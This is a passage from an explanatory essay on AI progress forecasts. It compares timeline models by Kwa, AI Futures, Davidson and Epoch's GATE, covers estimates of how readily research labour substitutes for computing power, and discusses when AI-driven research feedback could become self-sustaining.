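| 1.5 | 2,800-fold | Early 2029 |
| 2.85 | 3.5 million-fold | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 | 4.4 billion-fold | Late 2034 |

The middle value gives a date within about a year of Kwa's median. This calculation ignores AI's growing help with research, the rising difficulty of research, and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029. These effects seem to mostly cancel out in his model.

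In Kwa's own tests, v and β affected the date most. Labour's share of research hardly mattered, because labour and computing power both grow quickly in the model. With mid-range values of 0.21 for α and 0.69 for ζ, raising automation from a third to 99% multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 67 but research output by only 2.4. If computing power grew 67-fold instead, research output would increase 18-fold.

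The superhuman AI researcher is the milestone in the AI Futures Model closest to Kwa's, since the automated coder milestone covers only coding. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model gives a median date of 2030 for that milestone, which he moves to 2031 to account for factors outside the model. Dropping 25 parameters therefore changes the date by about two years, less than changing the shape of the time horizon curve does.

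This agreement is evidence that most of the extra detail isn't needed to forecast a date, but only weak evidence that the date is right. Kwa based his parameter values on educated guesses from other timeline models and on asking people, so his forecast isn't independent. He also thought testing the model on earlier data probably wasn't feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

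### Adding the rest of the economy

Tom Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE cover the economics in more detail. Both follow Cotra in basing the training requirement on the human brain. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI does more of the tasks, software improves faster, which raises effective compute again. GATE adds the effect of AI on the wider economy, which then pays for more computing power.

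According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model, corrected for faster progress than he expected, now gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median values give 2034. These dates are for AI that can do nearly all kinds of work, so they aren't directly comparable with Kwa's.

The AI Futures forecasters consider benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain. They also point out that neither Davidson nor GATE claims to model progress well after AI has taken over AI research.

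More generally, links between AI and the economy are difficult to add because the strength of each one must be estimated. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that including the economy requires five more estimates. They found little direct evidence for one of these, how much an improvement in AI raises economic output. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

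Cunningham and colleagues leave these links out of their main calculation, partly because the larger economic effects take longer. Omitting them is reasonable for forecasting the next few years, but not for predicting whether companies will be able to keep buying more computing power.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI companies need people to think of ideas and computing power to test them. If AI suddenly supplied a hundred times as much research labour, progress would depend on how much that labour could achieve with the same number of chips. Better planning might let researchers learn more from small experiments, but some ideas may work only at large scale, and testing those would take many chips.

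Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, or how readily companies switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and growth in one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits output.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their spending between staff and computing power. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests that they were replacing labour with computing power. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

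Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments at close to the scale of the largest models, instead of total computing power. If the price of computing power falls to a tenth while the largest models grow a hundredfold, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. By this measure, the companies spent more on experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that the companies couldn't replace them with labour. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

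The table shows why this matters. It assumes that labour and computing power start with equal weight and labour then increases 100-fold while computing power stays the same. The figure for the AI Futures Model is its median, as reported by METR.

| Assumption | Elasticity | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate based on total computing power | 2.58 | 35-fold |
| Kwa's model | 1 | 10-fold |
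| AI Futures Model | 0.87 | 6.8-fold |
| Estimate based on large experiments | About 0 | None |

Kwa's value of 1 is a common simplification, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also used it. Lifland objected that it implies unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models, so the choice hardly matters. The table supports him on the difference between 1 and 0.87, but it shows how wrong both models would be if the true value were close to zero.

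The elasticity also determines whether AI research can keep accelerating without more computing power. If it is above 1, acceleration requires the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, research would have to get easier as technology improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for an estimate based on counting experiments. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training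 runs that year. An error in the ratio could bias both results unless it stayed constant over time.

When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. An estimate below 1 would rule out endless acceleration in their model under normal assumptions, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. The lower estimate would matter less in the short run, because a 100-fold increase in labour would still raise research effort about sevenfold.

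A more detailed model can't remove this uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids it by modelling only how AI labour replaces human labour. It leaves a full account of computing power to later research.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear what equation describes how people, AI and computing power combine to produce research, because nobody understands well enough how human and AI abilities differ. But they argue that forecasters can find out whether progress is sustaining its own acceleration today without that equation, as long as they know the current strength of each link in the feedback loop.

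They get their 15% threshold by tracing a feedback loop. Software that is 1% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, research effort rises by about 1%. If that in turn makes software 1% more efficient, the first gain has produced another of the same size. Any stronger link would make progress accelerate by itself.

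Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point, based on engineers at Anthropic who reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since the launch of coding agents, and 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported increase is very likely too high. If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% a point.

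The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumption that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency grew tenfold instead, as one cited estimate suggests, the threshold would be about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18%. So even if the form of the model is right, uncertainty about its parameters is enough to reverse the conclusion.

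Companies could narrow this uncertainty by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or computing power. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

To predict timing, a model also needs the delay before an improvement in AI feeds back into research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model with only three quantities: this delay, how much AI improves later research, and how quickly progress gets harder. Kwa's equations have no such delay, so a breakthrough in software speeds up research immediately.

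Measuring the loop today also doesn't show how long it will last, because AI might improve only some of the software that training depends on. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, but further improvements to that process save almost nothing.

An even simpler example from Cunningham and colleagues shows how two models can agree about the past and disagree about automation. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, T the computing power used for training, and C the capability of the resulting model. One possibility is

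C = A × T.

Another is that better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A has never exceeded T, the two equations fit the past equally well. Suppose A and T have both reached 10, so C is 100 under either equation. AI then takes over the research and raises A to 1,000, while the company's computing power stays the same. The first equation now gives a capability of 10,000, and the second still gives 100.

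Cunningham and colleagues present the second equation as an extreme case but consider the first one wrong. They cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms had made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 times at small ones.
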